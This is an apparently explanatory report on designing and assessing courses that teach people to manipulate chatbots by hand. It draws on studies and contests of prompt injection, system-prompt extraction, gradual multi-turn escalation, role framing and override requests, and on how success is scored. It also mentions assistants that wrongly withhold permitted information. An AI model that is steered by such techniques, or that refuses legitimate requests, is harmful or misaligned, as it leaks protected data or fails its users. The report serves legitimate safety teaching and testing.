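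Flags are harmless too, and they make success easy to check. IMDA gave each participant a different flag so that nobody could pass on an answer, but this may have made the tasks slightly unequal. In one case, an application gave a friendly reply to a question in Khmer without mentioning its flag, but the same question got a full disclosure when the application held a different flag. IMDA suspects that the model processed the two random strings differently. Chance could also explain the difference, since identical messages to these applications did not always produce the same result. Either way, a trainee may fail with a message that is as good as one that worked for another trainee.

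### Time, teams and hints

Fourteen tasks in three hours leave less than 13 minutes for each. IMDA also used "fastest to the flag" scoring, which reduced a task's value as more people solved it. The time pressure keeps the session lively but discourages the patience that a long conversation needs. A participant with ten minutes left will sensibly try several short messages before starting an eight-turn sequence.

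Dana-Farber's two-hour session produced fewer than four documented attempts per person, and Wen and colleagues list the short time as a limitation. The NIST exercise ran over September and October 2024. With more time, people can return to a failed conversation with a new idea, but organisers cannot easily watch or help participants who work at home for weeks. Microsoft's public labs have no time limit, which suits self-study but gives no practice in deciding when to give up.

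IMDA made participants work alone and forbade them to share flags, so it could tell who had solved what. An employer would need to know this if the exercise counted towards a qualification. At Dana-Farber, the organisers mixed doctors, researchers, students and people from industry in four teams of about ten to get a variety of approaches.

A team probably finds more than a trainee working alone, but its success doesn't show that every member can do the work. If ten people share one conversation, some may only watch. Pairs are a reasonable compromise for a multi-turn lab. One trainee writes the next message while the other argues for a different one, and they swap roles after each attempt.

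A task description can contain a hint that is easy to miss. Microsoft's multi-turn labs name the method in the description, so the trainee practises carrying out an escalation without having to decide whether escalation is the right approach. This is a sensible way to begin, and the instructor could leave the name out of later exercises. Researchers at KAIST, a Korean university, offered participants strategy cards to consult if they got stuck, which lets people try on their own first. An instructor who uses cards this way should record who consulted them, since solving a task with help is a different result from solving it alone.

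### The debrief

IMDA held a feedback session after the challenge, and some of what participants reported there or in their notes would not have shown up in their scores. Singaporean participants found that everyday Malay worked better than formal Malay translated from English. Vietnamese participants finished their easy tasks within half an hour, but had less success when they tried the same Vietnamese messages on applications set up for other languages.

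A debrief on a multi-turn lab can be more detailed if the organiser has kept the conversations. The class can reread those from the inflation lab, find the reply where the assistant first changed its tone, and ask whether the trainee noticed at the time. The class should also hear from trainees who failed, because people can easily mistake a good message for a bad one when a refusal follows it.

In a workshop described in Tech Policy Press' *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond*, participants first thought through what could go wrong with a practice chatbot, such as a "Virtual Therapist", then tested it and learned to turn their results into recommendations. The planning and the work on recommendations leave less time for attacks, but they are probably worth including for engineers and reviewers, who will have to fix or report what they find.

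### What the instructions change

Trainees also receive a page of instructions, which organisers often think about less than the target or the scoring. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier works to see what such instructions contain; 38 involved human attackers and 190 described automated methods. They found thirteen ways in which the instructions, and the exercises they set up, differ.

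| Dimension | Range |
|---|---|
| Domain | Any bad behaviour, or one named area such as medicine |
| Length | One line to several hundred words |
| Examples | None, suggested topics, or complete sample attacks |
| Definitions of harm | None, a brief explanation, or detailed categories |
| Expertise | Anyone, or licensed professionals and security specialists |
| Target and access | A chat window, or direct program access to an agent |
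| Conduct | Firm limits, or orders to ignore ethics (for programs) |
| Role | Prompting only, or separate prompting, judging and reporting |
| Evaluation | A yes-or-no mark afterwards, or scores during the attack |
| Format of findings | Free notes, or a fixed template |
| Resources | Thirty minutes to two weeks; sometimes a cap on attempts |
| Timing | Everyone together, or each person separately |
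| Incentives | Payment, prizes or an appeal to help make AI safer |

Some of these settings directly affect the conversations participants can have. KAIST told participants to hold multi-turn conversations, Anthropic discouraged covering several topics in one conversation, and Meta limited each message to 30 words. One competition gave no points to submissions that exceeded a set number of turns. An organiser who copies such a limit may rule out the multi-turn manipulation the course is meant to teach.

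Feffer and colleagues then tested whether instructions affect results. They took five sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta, KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for people. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, to the body and to mental health) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. The least detailed versions named only the general kind of harm, the middle ones named a type within it, and the most detailed added a specific example.

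The same language model then wrote 100 attack messages for each version, and an automatic procedure refined them. Sending the messages to five target models produced 22,500 attacks, 20,812 of which gave usable results. Another model scored each reply on a ten-point scale, and a score of six or more counted as success.

| Property of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
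| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Specificity | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a definition may draw attention to the boundary and trigger a refusal. They suspect that short instructions leave the attacker free to use what it already knows and long ones supply useful context, while medium ones do neither well. Both explanations are guesses. The ranking of short and long instructions is also uncertain, because short ones did better once the analysis accounted for the other differences.

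Whether more specific instructions work better depends on the kind of harm. As instructions became more specific, success fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy harm and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. The most specific instructions did best only for psychological harm, at 22.7%. A single rule about how precisely to name the target would therefore be wrong for some objectives.

The instructions had a real but modest effect. The four properties in the table explained about 6% of the variation in success, and adding the target, the kind of harm and the original template raised this to about 10%. Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, close to the 1.31 for changing the target model.

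### What a course designer may infer

All the attackers were models, and nobody knows whether trainees would respond the same way. A person can ask the instructor what a definition means, or ignore a dull example. The judge scored one message and one reply at a time, so the results don't directly show how instructions affect a conversation.

The findings on examples and definitions have a further weakness. Feffer and colleagues assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail, but only noted which of the five original sets of instructions had examples or definitions. The comparison for examples therefore sets the Anthropic and AI Security Institute instructions against the other three, which differed in many other ways. The researchers counted Anthropic's suggested topics as examples, although these were not finished attacks. They also measured length afterwards instead of assigning it.

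Feffer and colleagues repeated the tests with a frontier model, and the results were less uniform than their summary suggests. Length made no clear difference to attacks on that model alone. When the model was the attacker, the effects of examples and definitions remained statistically clear only if the researchers didn't adjust for differences between the five originals. Those differences are the main reason for doubting the two effects, so the unadjusted analysis doesn't settle whether they are real.

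Designers have reason to include the instructions in the record of an exercise. If this year's class gets the assistant to swear more often than last year's, the organiser needs to know whether someone rewrote the task sheet in between. Instructions also limit what people look for, so a class told only to extract passwords provides almost no evidence about whether the application gives harmful advice.

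Suggested topics take little effort to provide and are worth trying, preferably several different ones so that trainees don't all copy the same approach. Definitions are worth including despite the result for them, because a course isn't trying to achieve the highest possible success rate, and trainees and reviewers have to agree on what counts as success. In the inflation lab, for example, the organiser should decide beforehand whether a mild "damn" is enough.

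The study gives no good grounds for choosing a particular length, but an organiser with enough trainees could test the course's own task sheet. The organiser would randomly give half the class a version of the inflation lab with suggested topics and the other half a version without them. Both groups would use the same model and have the same message limit. Feffer and colleagues say that their simulations cannot replace research with people. This comparison would provide some of that research, and the only extra material it would need is a second version of the task sheet.

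## What skills do trainees build, and is there evidence that they learn them?

The most detailed account of how people manipulate language models by hand is *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023). It draws on interviews with 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. Some worked on professional red teams, but most manipulated models mainly out of curiosity and in their own time. Their jobs ranged from research scientist to game designer. PLOS One, a peer-reviewed journal, published the study in January 2025.

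Inie and colleagues found 12 strategies and 35 more specific techniques in the interviews, and sorted them into five families.

| Family | What the person does | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Changes the form of the text, such as its style or encoding | 3 |
| Rhetoric | Persuades, distracts or asks for slightly more each turn | 2 |
| Possible worlds | Describes a setting in which different rules apply | 2 |
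| Fictionalising | Uses a genre, a story or a role | 3 |
| Stratagems | Exploits how the model works, for example by regenerating a reply | 2 |

Techniques go out of date sooner than strategies. One interviewee thought that the classic form of prompt injection might have lasted only from early to late 2022. A course that made trainees memorise all 35 techniques would now be teaching many outdated ones. The interviewees' descriptions of their working habits have probably aged better. An instructor can teach and check each habit separately, although the interviewees weren't designing a syllabus and the interviews can't show that these habits lead to more success.

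### Five things to practise

To decide what to type first, a trainee has to break an objective such as "get the guest's name" into smaller results she can check along the way, such as whether the library assistant will confirm that there is a guest, talk about past guests, or name a genre. One interviewee took this approach to the thought experiment about a machine that turns the world into paper clips. He first asked how to get more paper clips, then asked about larger and larger quantities.

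Beginners often skip planning. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people to get a fake news story out of GPT-3.5. Of the 46 who rated their knowledge of jailbreaking as low, 39 started by sending the forbidden request directly, compared with 11 of the 46 who rated it higher. All these direct requests failed. Then 21 of the novices made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and those failed too. A direct request is still a useful baseline, but trainees need a different plan for when it fails.

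A trainee also has to work out what triggered a refusal. It could be a word in her last message, the kind of information she wanted, something earlier in the conversation, or a filter. She should write down her guess before sending the next message, since almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. One interviewee looked for problems in each output and worked backwards to the instruction that would fix them. Another wrote the system prompt himself so that he could tell whether a reply really disclosed something. An instructor can get a similar benefit by showing the class the system prompt after the exercise so that trainees can check their guesses.

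Attackers may learn from attempts that nearly succeed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed 563,349 attack records from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players guard an imaginary bank account with instructions to a language model and try to break into other players' accounts. An attack succeeds only if the model's whole reply is "access granted". In 9,621 of the cases examined, the reply began with those words but continued, so the attack failed. In 58% of these cases, the same attacker got in within an hour, almost always with a different text. This is consistent with attackers reading the reply and correcting their message, although persistent attackers might have got in anyway.

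A trainee has to change one thing at a time to find out which correction worked. An interviewee who looked for bias made a grid with 10 or 20 approaches along one side and attributes such as age, race and gender along the other, then tried the combinations. A grid for the library could list who the visitor claims to be along one side and how much of the guest's name she asks for along the other.

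Each combination needs several attempts because the same message can succeed once and fail the next time. If one wording gets the name in one of five fresh chats and another gets it in three of five, the difference could easily be due to chance. Longer conversations are harder to compare because the assistant's earlier replies also vary from run to run. An instructor with developer access can avoid this by resending an identical history and changing only the last message.

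Sometimes the conversation history is the problem. One interviewee said that once a model has put werewolves in a story, you have to go back to the point before they appeared. Others opened a new session. In the library, a trainee may do better to abandon a chat with three refusals in it, but she would also lose any progress she had made with the assistant. She can open a new chat and repeat only the turns that worked.

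The interviews contain no rule for when to restart, so an instructor has to invent one, such as restarting after two refusals that reveal nothing new. Setting the rule before the attempt is worthwhile, since trainees otherwise tend to carry on because of the effort they have already put in.

### Writing it down

Most interviewees had no structured way to keep track of their prompts or the model's outputs, and many thought they should have one. One described his notes as "kind of a jumbled mess". Poor records matter more for employees, whose colleagues have to fix the weaknesses they find, than for hobbyists, who can just post a screenshot.

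A usable record of the library attempt contains the whole conversation, including the turns that failed, along with the date, the model and its version, the system prompt if the trainee knows it, and any setting that controls randomness. It also includes how many times she tried the sequence and how often it worked, such as the assistant revealing the name in two of ten fresh chats, because that frequency affects decisions about how urgent the repair is.

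*The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024), a workshop plan, sets aside 45 minutes for two exercises and has participants write a one-page report of what they found, as expert red teamers do. An instructor could then give each report to someone who hasn't seen the conversation and ask them to reproduce the result. If ten attempts fail, either the report leaves something out or the original success was luck.

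Organisers can also require teams to submit a record of their work in order to score. In the contests that Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, teams used language models to solve conventional security puzzles and had to submit their full conversation logs or the recorded steps of their AI agents. Teams got no points for a correct answer unless the log showed how they had reached it. The same rule would suit a course on manipulation, because instructors there mainly want to assess the conversation.

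### What 48 students managed in two hours

In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues at Sapienza University of Rome gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack Minerva, an Italian language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The nine tasks included getting the model to show gender bias, give harmful information, break an arbitrary rule in its system prompt or reveal a hidden word. The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 (13.6%) succeeded.

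The researchers labelled each conversation with the methods it used. A conversation that combined a role with false urgency counts in two rows of this table, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Family | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made trigger strings found by software | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| Building up or planting content in the conversation | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
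| Roles, fiction and harmless-looking pretexts | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Distraction and overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Claims of special authority | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Disguised text | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

Every family of techniques did better than plain requests, and Giarrusso and colleagues conclude that techniques significantly raise the success rate. But the students chose their own methods and may have sent plain requests mostly as a first try or on the harder tasks. A fair comparison would have required assigning the methods at random.

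The second row includes gradual escalation, which succeeded in 12 of 36 conversations when students used it on its own. That is far above the overall rate, but with so few conversations the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 50%. The task of breaking an arbitrary rule also had a high success rate (48%), which would raise the success rate of any method students used often on that task.

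The conversations were also short, averaging about three messages, so "gradual" escalation often meant only two or three steps. Each student produced about 28 conversations in two hours, although some were branches that may have shared their opening turns. The challenge shows that students can get results quickly against a weak target, but it provides much less evidence that they can work patiently over ten or fifteen turns.

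### Getting better at the exercise or at the skill

Suppose a trainee can't get the assistant to reveal a guest's name at ten o'clock but has done so three times by noon. She may have become better at reading refusals, but she may also have found this assistant's one weakness or heard a neighbour say what worked. Only getting better at reading refusals will help her test a different product.

To show that a course builds lasting skill, an organiser would need to test people before and after it, compare them with a similar untrained group, and test them again some weeks later, using an application they hadn't seen before. No published trial appears to have done this for multi-turn manipulation. Accounts of existing courses mostly describe what is taught. At Portland State University, students attack language model applications in a series of labs, from leaking system prompts to planting instructions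 in documents. Feng and Baker-Robinson (2025) write in *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* that this gives students "a deeper awareness" of security, but they report no test of it. Small classroom projects have found that students feel more confident after attacking chatbots, but confidence isn't a measure of skill.

Comparing trainees' success rates before and after a course could easily mislead, because success depends heavily on the model they attack. *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports that a pool of 127 paid red-teamers succeeded 36.2% of the time against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% of the time against a version trained to resist such attacks. If a class were tested on the resistant version before the course and the original afterwards, its success rate might triple without any learning. The task sheet also has to stay the same, since Feffer and colleagues found that the wording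 of the instructions alone shifts the results of automated attacks.

Copying can also be mistaken for skill. Players of the game Tensor Trust could read every attack made on their own account. Within a week, they had reused 10.0% of the texts that had beaten them, compared with 0.03% of similar texts that were circulating but never reached them. Most of the reuse was verbatim. Attacks succeeded 16.4% of the time when the player had received the text before first using it, and 4.1% of the time when the player was the first to use it.

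Some of that difference arises because players picked texts they had already seen work. The same thing happens when trainees in a class swap solutions. The class's success rate goes up, and the organiser can't tell how many trainees could write a working message themselves. Sharing may still be good teaching, since examples are useful and professionals often share methods. But the final test needs a target against which the shared texts don't work.

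Tensor Trust also includes something close to a before-and-after test of defence skills. When players lost to an attack and came back within a week, they changed their defence in 78% of cases. The success rate of later attacks of the same kind then fell by 24.5 percentage points more against them than against other defenders over the same period. That estimate is based on only 203 cases, and players returned after just 27% of all successful attacks. These players had repaired a known weakness after seeing the text that exploited it, so the result doesn't show whether they would have written a better defence against an unfamiliar kind of attack.

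### Experience and skill

People who say they know more about jailbreaking seem to be better at it. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, experienced participants got detailed forbidden answers more often, and more of them succeeded in several different ways. Some novices failed on every attempt.

This fits the idea that the skill can be learned, but it isn't evidence about training, because the participants were taught only what a jailbreak is. People who are good at persuading models may also be more likely to keep doing it, and so gain more experience. The participants rated themselves, and they sent each message in a new conversation, so the study didn't test multi-turn skill. In their feedback afterwards, participants raised the idea of moving gradually from a harmless question to the forbidden one. The researchers tried this briefly, and it failed halfway.

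Experience also had a drawback. The experienced group relied heavily on prompts they already knew, while the novices came up with a wider variety, including a pretext that worked for everyone who tried it. An instructor who begins with a catalogue of famous attacks may therefore see trainees succeed sooner but produce fewer new ideas. Letting trainees try first, before seeing any examples, would preserve some of that variety.

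### Lessons from capture-the-flag teaching

The nearest established practice is the capture-the-flag exercise, which security teachers have used for decades. Xi and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, say that such exercises improve motivation and conceptual understanding compared with traditional labs. That supports using the format, but the finding applies less well to the skill itself. A trainee can understand a chatbot's weakness and still fail to exploit it on the next try, whereas a conventional puzzle usually responds the same way each time, so someone who has understood the flaw can exploit it again.

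The format has also become less reliable as a test. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) examined six years of data from Carnegie Mellon University's security competitions for learners. They report a 43-point gap in improvement rates between cohorts before and after AI tools became available, and that the median time to the first solution of a hard challenge was five minutes in 2026. They conclude that students can now get the right answer without building the skill. The cohorts may differ in other ways, but the warning applies directly to manipulation training, where a trainee can ask one chatbot to write the messages for another.

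In Yu and colleagues' experiment, help from ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, made no statistically significant difference, but current models are much better at this kind of work. In the 2025 contest run by Xi and colleagues, teams that steered a model by hand solved an average of 2.7 of 16 puzzles, while the three teams that combined human steering with autonomous agents averaged 7.7. The groups were tiny and probably differed in experience. Still, instructors who want to measure trainees have to decide whether to allow AI help and apply the same rule in both tests.

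### Knowing about a risk and acting on it

A course may change what people say without changing what they do. In *Aware but Unprepared*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this using Bifröst, a classroom system with a coding assistant they had secretly trained to suggest insecure code. Their 61 undergraduates appeared well prepared, since 51 had completed security coursework and 31 said they distrusted the security of AI-generated code.

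In the first programming task, 58 of the 61 students submitted code with the planted weakness, and in the second, 60 did. The task descriptions didn't mention security, because the researchers wanted to see whether students would check without a reminder. All three students who avoided the weakness in the first task had said they distrusted such code, but so had 28 of the 58 who submitted it. Coursework and a sceptical attitude were therefore not enough, though the study can't show that the coursework was useless, because it had no comparison group of students who had taken no security courses.

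The students then received a report explaining their mistakes. Among the 21 whose answers the researchers could match, the number who expressed distrust rose from 10 to 15. Park and colleagues didn't set another programming task, so they couldn't tell whether the students wrote safer code afterwards.

Someone who can spot a manipulation sequence in class, just after a lecture on the subject, may still miss one in ordinary support conversations. This problem matters more for engineers and reviewers than for people learning to attack a chatbot. It applies only partly to the latter, since they know that they are in an exercise and what they are looking for. A realistic follow-up test would add a few harmless, staged sequences to a reviewer's normal workload some weeks later, with the employer's permission and a proper explanation afterwards.

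*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports more encouraging results for short courses. One group of students attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and how to stay in control when using one. Two days later, they spent 90 minutes on six science problems with a language model's help. A control group did the same session without the workshop. The students who had attended handled the model better, even though the workshop's practice activities came from other subjects.

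This small study tested transfer with a control group, but after a delay of only two days. The students were also learning to be careful users, which is a different skill from steering a model into breaking a rule. The study is most useful here as a template, because its two-hour workshop is about as long as many red-teaming exercises.

Misinformation games come closer in one respect, because the player takes the manipulator's part. In *Bad News*, a browser game that Cambridge psychologists helped to develop, the player runs a fake news outlet and gains followers by using manipulative techniques. In experiments, players have tended to rate manipulative posts as less reliable after the game. The effect tends to fade unless something refreshes it, and critics have argued that some of it is a general increase in suspicion, which also affects accurate posts. General suspicion would be of little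 use to a reviewer, who has to tell manipulative customers from ordinary ones. The experiments give some reason to expect that playing the attacker helps people notice manipulation, but they didn't test whether it makes anyone a better attacker.

### A trial that could settle it

An employer could properly check whether trainees learn from the course without much extra material. The organiser would randomly assign half the applicants to take the course now and half to take it two months later. Everyone would take a test at the start and another after the first group finishes the course. One test could use the library assistant and the other the bookshop assistant. Half of each group would take the tests in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty wouldn't look like learning. The waiting group's scores would show how much people improve just from taking a test twice.

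Everyone would get the same message limit and task sheet, and nobody would be allowed to bring saved texts. Besides counting successes, the organiser could check each skill separately, for example by showing trainees a refusal and asking what triggered it, or by having a colleague try to reproduce a finding from the written record. The first group would take another test, on a third application, just before the second group's course begins.

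The main obstacle to such a trial is the number of participants it needs. If trained people reached a single test objective 50% of the time and untrained people 30% of the time, the trial would need about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving each person several objectives would reduce that number. A class of 20 would be too small even then, but a company that runs the course every month could pool a year's classes, provided it used the same model throughout.

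## How is success defined and scored?

The organiser of a trial like this needs a rule for counting successes and has to decide whether the count should measure how weak the target is or how skilled the trainees are. Exercises often use one number for both. If a class gets the library assistant to name the mystery guest 18 times, the assistant may be poorly protected, or a few people in the class may be very good at persuading it.

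Testers sometimes don't need a success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof". One conversation in which the assistant names the guest shows that it can happen, and the library can start on a repair. Rates matter when someone compares two targets, two classes or two trainees.

### Ways to decide that an attempt worked

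Scoring requires the least judgement when the target is a secret string. At IMDA's event, participants submitted the string they had extracted, and the platform checked it. This kind of check also rejects invented answers. If the library assistant makes up a guest's name, a judge who doesn't know the real one might count it as a success.

The check can miss a partial disclosure. In one example IMDA published, the password was "sunflower". The application's reply left out the word but included hints about growth, beauty and something a gardener might cultivate. IMDA classed this as no leak, although many people could guess the word from those hints.

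A string also doesn't show how the participant got it. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses HackerOne's contest, where some teams solved the last task without the feature the designers expected them to exploit. The organisers accepted this because they graded outcomes. An instructor teaching multi-turn manipulation also needs the transcript, because a trainee may get the string with one encoded message and never practise a sequence of turns.

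Organisers must also choose how to convert solved tasks into points. IMDA awarded at most 450 points for an easy task and 500 for a hard one, so its ranking mostly reflected how many tasks people solved and how quickly. Someone who solved two easy tasks early would outscore someone who solved only the hardest task.

When the objective is a kind of text, such as swearing about inflation, someone has to read the reply and answer yes or no. That can be difficult even for harmless objectives. NIST (2025) asked people to read conversations with television, meal-planning and travel assistants and judge whether the assistant had broken its rules. They answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. If the form had offered only yes and no, they would have had to pick one in those 111 cases.

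A graded rubric can record partial success, but two rubrics with the same number of levels can measure different things. The human graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) scored willingness to comply on a five-level scale, so a confident answer that would fail in practice could still get a 5. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, reserved the top score for complete, directly usable content, so the same answer could score much lower there.

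Some rubrics compare replies with those of an unprotected model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an attack succeeds if the reply earns at least half the score of a reply from a model without safeguards. This comparison helps because a poor answer is weak evidence that the safeguards worked if the unprotected model couldn't have done much better.

Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that grades the technique by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could discover it. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

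The severity of a finding is a poor measure of a trainee's skill. On Anthropic's scale, a technique that is already public gets the maximum score for discoverability, while one that took months of specialist work can get zero. A trainee who copies a famous jailbreak might therefore produce a more severe finding than a colleague who invents a subtle one.

Another possible measure is the number of turns an attempt takes to succeed. NIST lists it in its training slides for red-teamers, along with the number and types of weaknesses found and the share of attempts that succeed. But failed attempts have no such number, so a trainee who gives up on every hard objective may average very few turns. It is safer to report the share of all attempts that had succeeded by the second turn, by the fifth, and so on.

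### The rule for a whole conversation

Under the formal rule that Li and colleagues use, the judge's score sₜ has to reach the threshold τ at some turn t within the turn budget N:

∃ t ≤ N such that sₜ ≥ τ.

Suppose a judge scores five turns with the library assistant as 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4. With a threshold of 4 and a budget of five turns, the attempt succeeds at the last turn. Lowering the budget to four turns or raising the threshold to 5 would make it fail, while lowering the threshold to 3 would make it succeed at turn three. The organiser should therefore set the threshold and the turn budget before seeing any conversations.

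The threshold can change a result considerably. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied two thresholds to the same judgements on a five-point scale. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. With another judge, which scored from 0 to 10, the threshold hardly mattered because most scores were near 0 or 10.

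The organiser also has to decide what the judge reads. In the simplest version of the rule, the judge scores only the latest reply. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) warns that scoring only the final reply can under-count attacks that spread forbidden content over several replies.

Li and colleagues also distinguish the judge, which measures success, from the monitor, which protects the application in use. The distinction matters when the model writes the guest's name but a guardrail blocks the reply, so the model has broken its rule without revealing anything to the visitor. An exercise on the whole application should probably count this as a failed attempt, but the organiser should still record it because the library is now relying on one layer of protection.

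### A pilot of fifteen conversations

Owiredu-Ashley's March 2026 pilot applied this kind of rule with a threshold of 4 and a limit of ten rounds. An attacking program pursued five objectives against each of three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, in one conversation per objective. The same three models separately scored each reply from 1 (outright refusal) to 5, and an attempt succeeded when at least two of them gave a reply 4 or more.

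Four of the 15 conversations succeeded. Three did so in round one, where all three judges gave a 5. In the fourth, the model refused in round one but complied in round two, after the program reframed the request. The successful conversations therefore took an average of 1.25 rounds, while the 11 failures all ran to ten.

Fifteen conversations are far too few to support general conclusions. Four successes out of 15 is 26.7%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 52%. Two conversations succeeded against Claude and one against each of the other models, a difference of one conversation. Owiredu-Ashley had planned 6,000 conversations but couldn't afford them, and warns against treating any result as a stable property of a model.

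The pilot also can't show that opening messages matter more than later ones, because the attacking program was trained on single-message examples. In longer preliminary runs, it gradually stopped pursuing its objective and began thanking the target for its insights. A better attacker might have succeeded more often in rounds three to ten.

The judges disagreed mostly about whether to score a refusal 1 or 2. This did not affect the success rate, because the success threshold was 4. It would matter in a course that rewarded trainees for moving the target from a flat refusal to a polite one.

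An attempt that succeeds in round one meets the formal rule, but the trainee hasn't shown any skill at sustaining a conversation. Course organisers would benefit from counting these successes separately, which takes little effort.

### Scoring the request and the reply separately

A judge who scores replies one at a time, as in this pilot, may miss their combined effect. On 24 November 2026, Scale, a company that tests models for AI developers, businesses and public bodies, published a framework that scores the conversation as a whole. The framework uses two scores (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, 2026).

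The first, "request posture", describes what the user asked for. Graders assign it before they read the reply, because the same request looks more malicious after a dangerous reply than after a harmless one. They also ignore cover stories, so a user who claims to be a security tester gets the same score as anyone else making the same request.

The second score, "capability uplift", measures how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. Graders ask what the user would still have to do. Someone who receives an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a target, while someone who receives working code only has to find a target.

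The two scores together determine whether a finding is critical, high or medium. Even a little help with a very harmful request counts as a failure, while a reply to a mild request fails only if it gives much more help. If a user asks for a tool to check their own code and the model supplies a working scanner, the finding is medium, but it becomes critical if the user has named a target.

If three partial answers add up to a working tool, Scale's graders treat the model as having provided the tool. In the library example, a trainee might ask for the guest's nationality, latest prize and first novel in three separate messages. None of the replies contains the name, but together they let the trainee find it with a search engine. A check for the exact name would miss this, but a grader using Scale's method would count the guest's identity as disclosed.

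Scoring the request first is harder when the conversation escalates, because the early messages are harmless and the later ones may make little sense without the replies. In an exercise, graders can instead score the objective on the trainee's task sheet. Reviewers of real users' conversations have no task sheet and must infer the intent from the messages.

Scale also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Its testers write about one topic in four ways and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. NIST used a similar definition in its pilot, where an assistant broke its rules if it released prohibited information or withheld permitted information. Red-teamers could succeed by getting the television assistant to withhold information about the actors' other shows. If withholding permitted information didn't count as a failure, the library could get a perfect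 score by making its assistant refuse every question about readings.

Oathout and colleagues report results for six models on 1,849 single prompts. The most permissive, a model with downloadable weights, produced a violation on 44% of them, while the two best stayed under 1%. Because each test was a single message, these figures don't measure how well the conversation-level scoring works.

### Thirty trainees, eighteen successes

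Suppose 30 trainees make five attempts each against the library assistant, and 18 of the 150 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 12%. If every attempt had the same independent 12% chance, the probability that a trainee succeeded at least once would be 1 − 0.88⁵, or about 47%, so we would expect about 14 of the 30 trainees to succeed at least once.

Now suppose the organiser finds that six trainees account for all 18 successes, so only 20% of the class succeeded at least once.

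| Figure | Calculation | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 18 of 150 attempts | How often this class's attempts work on this target |
| 47% | 1 − 0.88⁵ | Share of trainees expected to succeed at least once if all attempts had equal, independent chances |
| 20% | 6 of 30 trainees | Share of trainees who did succeed at least once |
| 60% | 18 of 30 attempts by those six | How often the successful trainees' attempts worked |

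The library would want the 12% if its visitors resembled the class, and the 60% if it worried about skilled and determined visitors. An employer who paid for the course would want the 20%. The 47% is only a prediction, but comparing it with the 20% shows how unevenly the successes were spread among the trainees. If every trainee had the same chance of success, only about one in 500 classes of this size would have six or fewer successful trainees.

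That result makes luck an unlikely explanation, but skill is not the only alternative. The six may have sat together and shared a message, or each may have found one by accident and sent it three times. The 60% is also probably a little too high, because the organiser picked those trainees after seeing them succeed. Testing them on another assistant would help with both problems. A trainee who failed five times may not be bad at this, since someone with a true 12% chance per attempt fails all five about half the time.

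Real contests show similar clustering. In the contest that Bozdemir and colleagues analysed, 74 players or teams solved the final challenge, and 72 of them had solved all ten others. The success rate on the final challenge depends on who is counted. The 74 were 14.7% of everyone who registered, 34.1% of "active" players (those who had solved at least one task) and 43.5% of those who opened the final challenge. The 98% success rate on the easiest task counts only active players, so it leaves out everyone who solved nothing.

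A statistical method called the Rasch model can estimate skill and difficulty together. It gives each person an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, and sets the chance of success at 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)). When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. *CWE-bench* (2026) fitted this model to AI agents that each tried 250 security tasks four times. For a task of median difficulty, the fitted model predicted success rates of 77%, 61% and 42% for the strongest, middle and weakest groups of agents.

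The method would suit a course in which the same trainees attack several assistants. If everyone attacks one assistant, it can't separate the trainees' ability from the assistant's weakness, because either could explain a high success rate. It also assumes that ability stays fixed during the test, but trainees may learn from their first four attempts before they make the fifth.

### How reliable are the judges?

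These calculations assume that every recorded success is real, which is usually safe when the criterion is a secret string. For other criteria, the first check is whether people agree with one another about which attempts succeeded.

Researchers often measure agreement between graders with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The plain percentage of matching grades can overstate how reliable graders are when almost every attempt fails, because two people who mark everything as a failure without reading it will agree completely.

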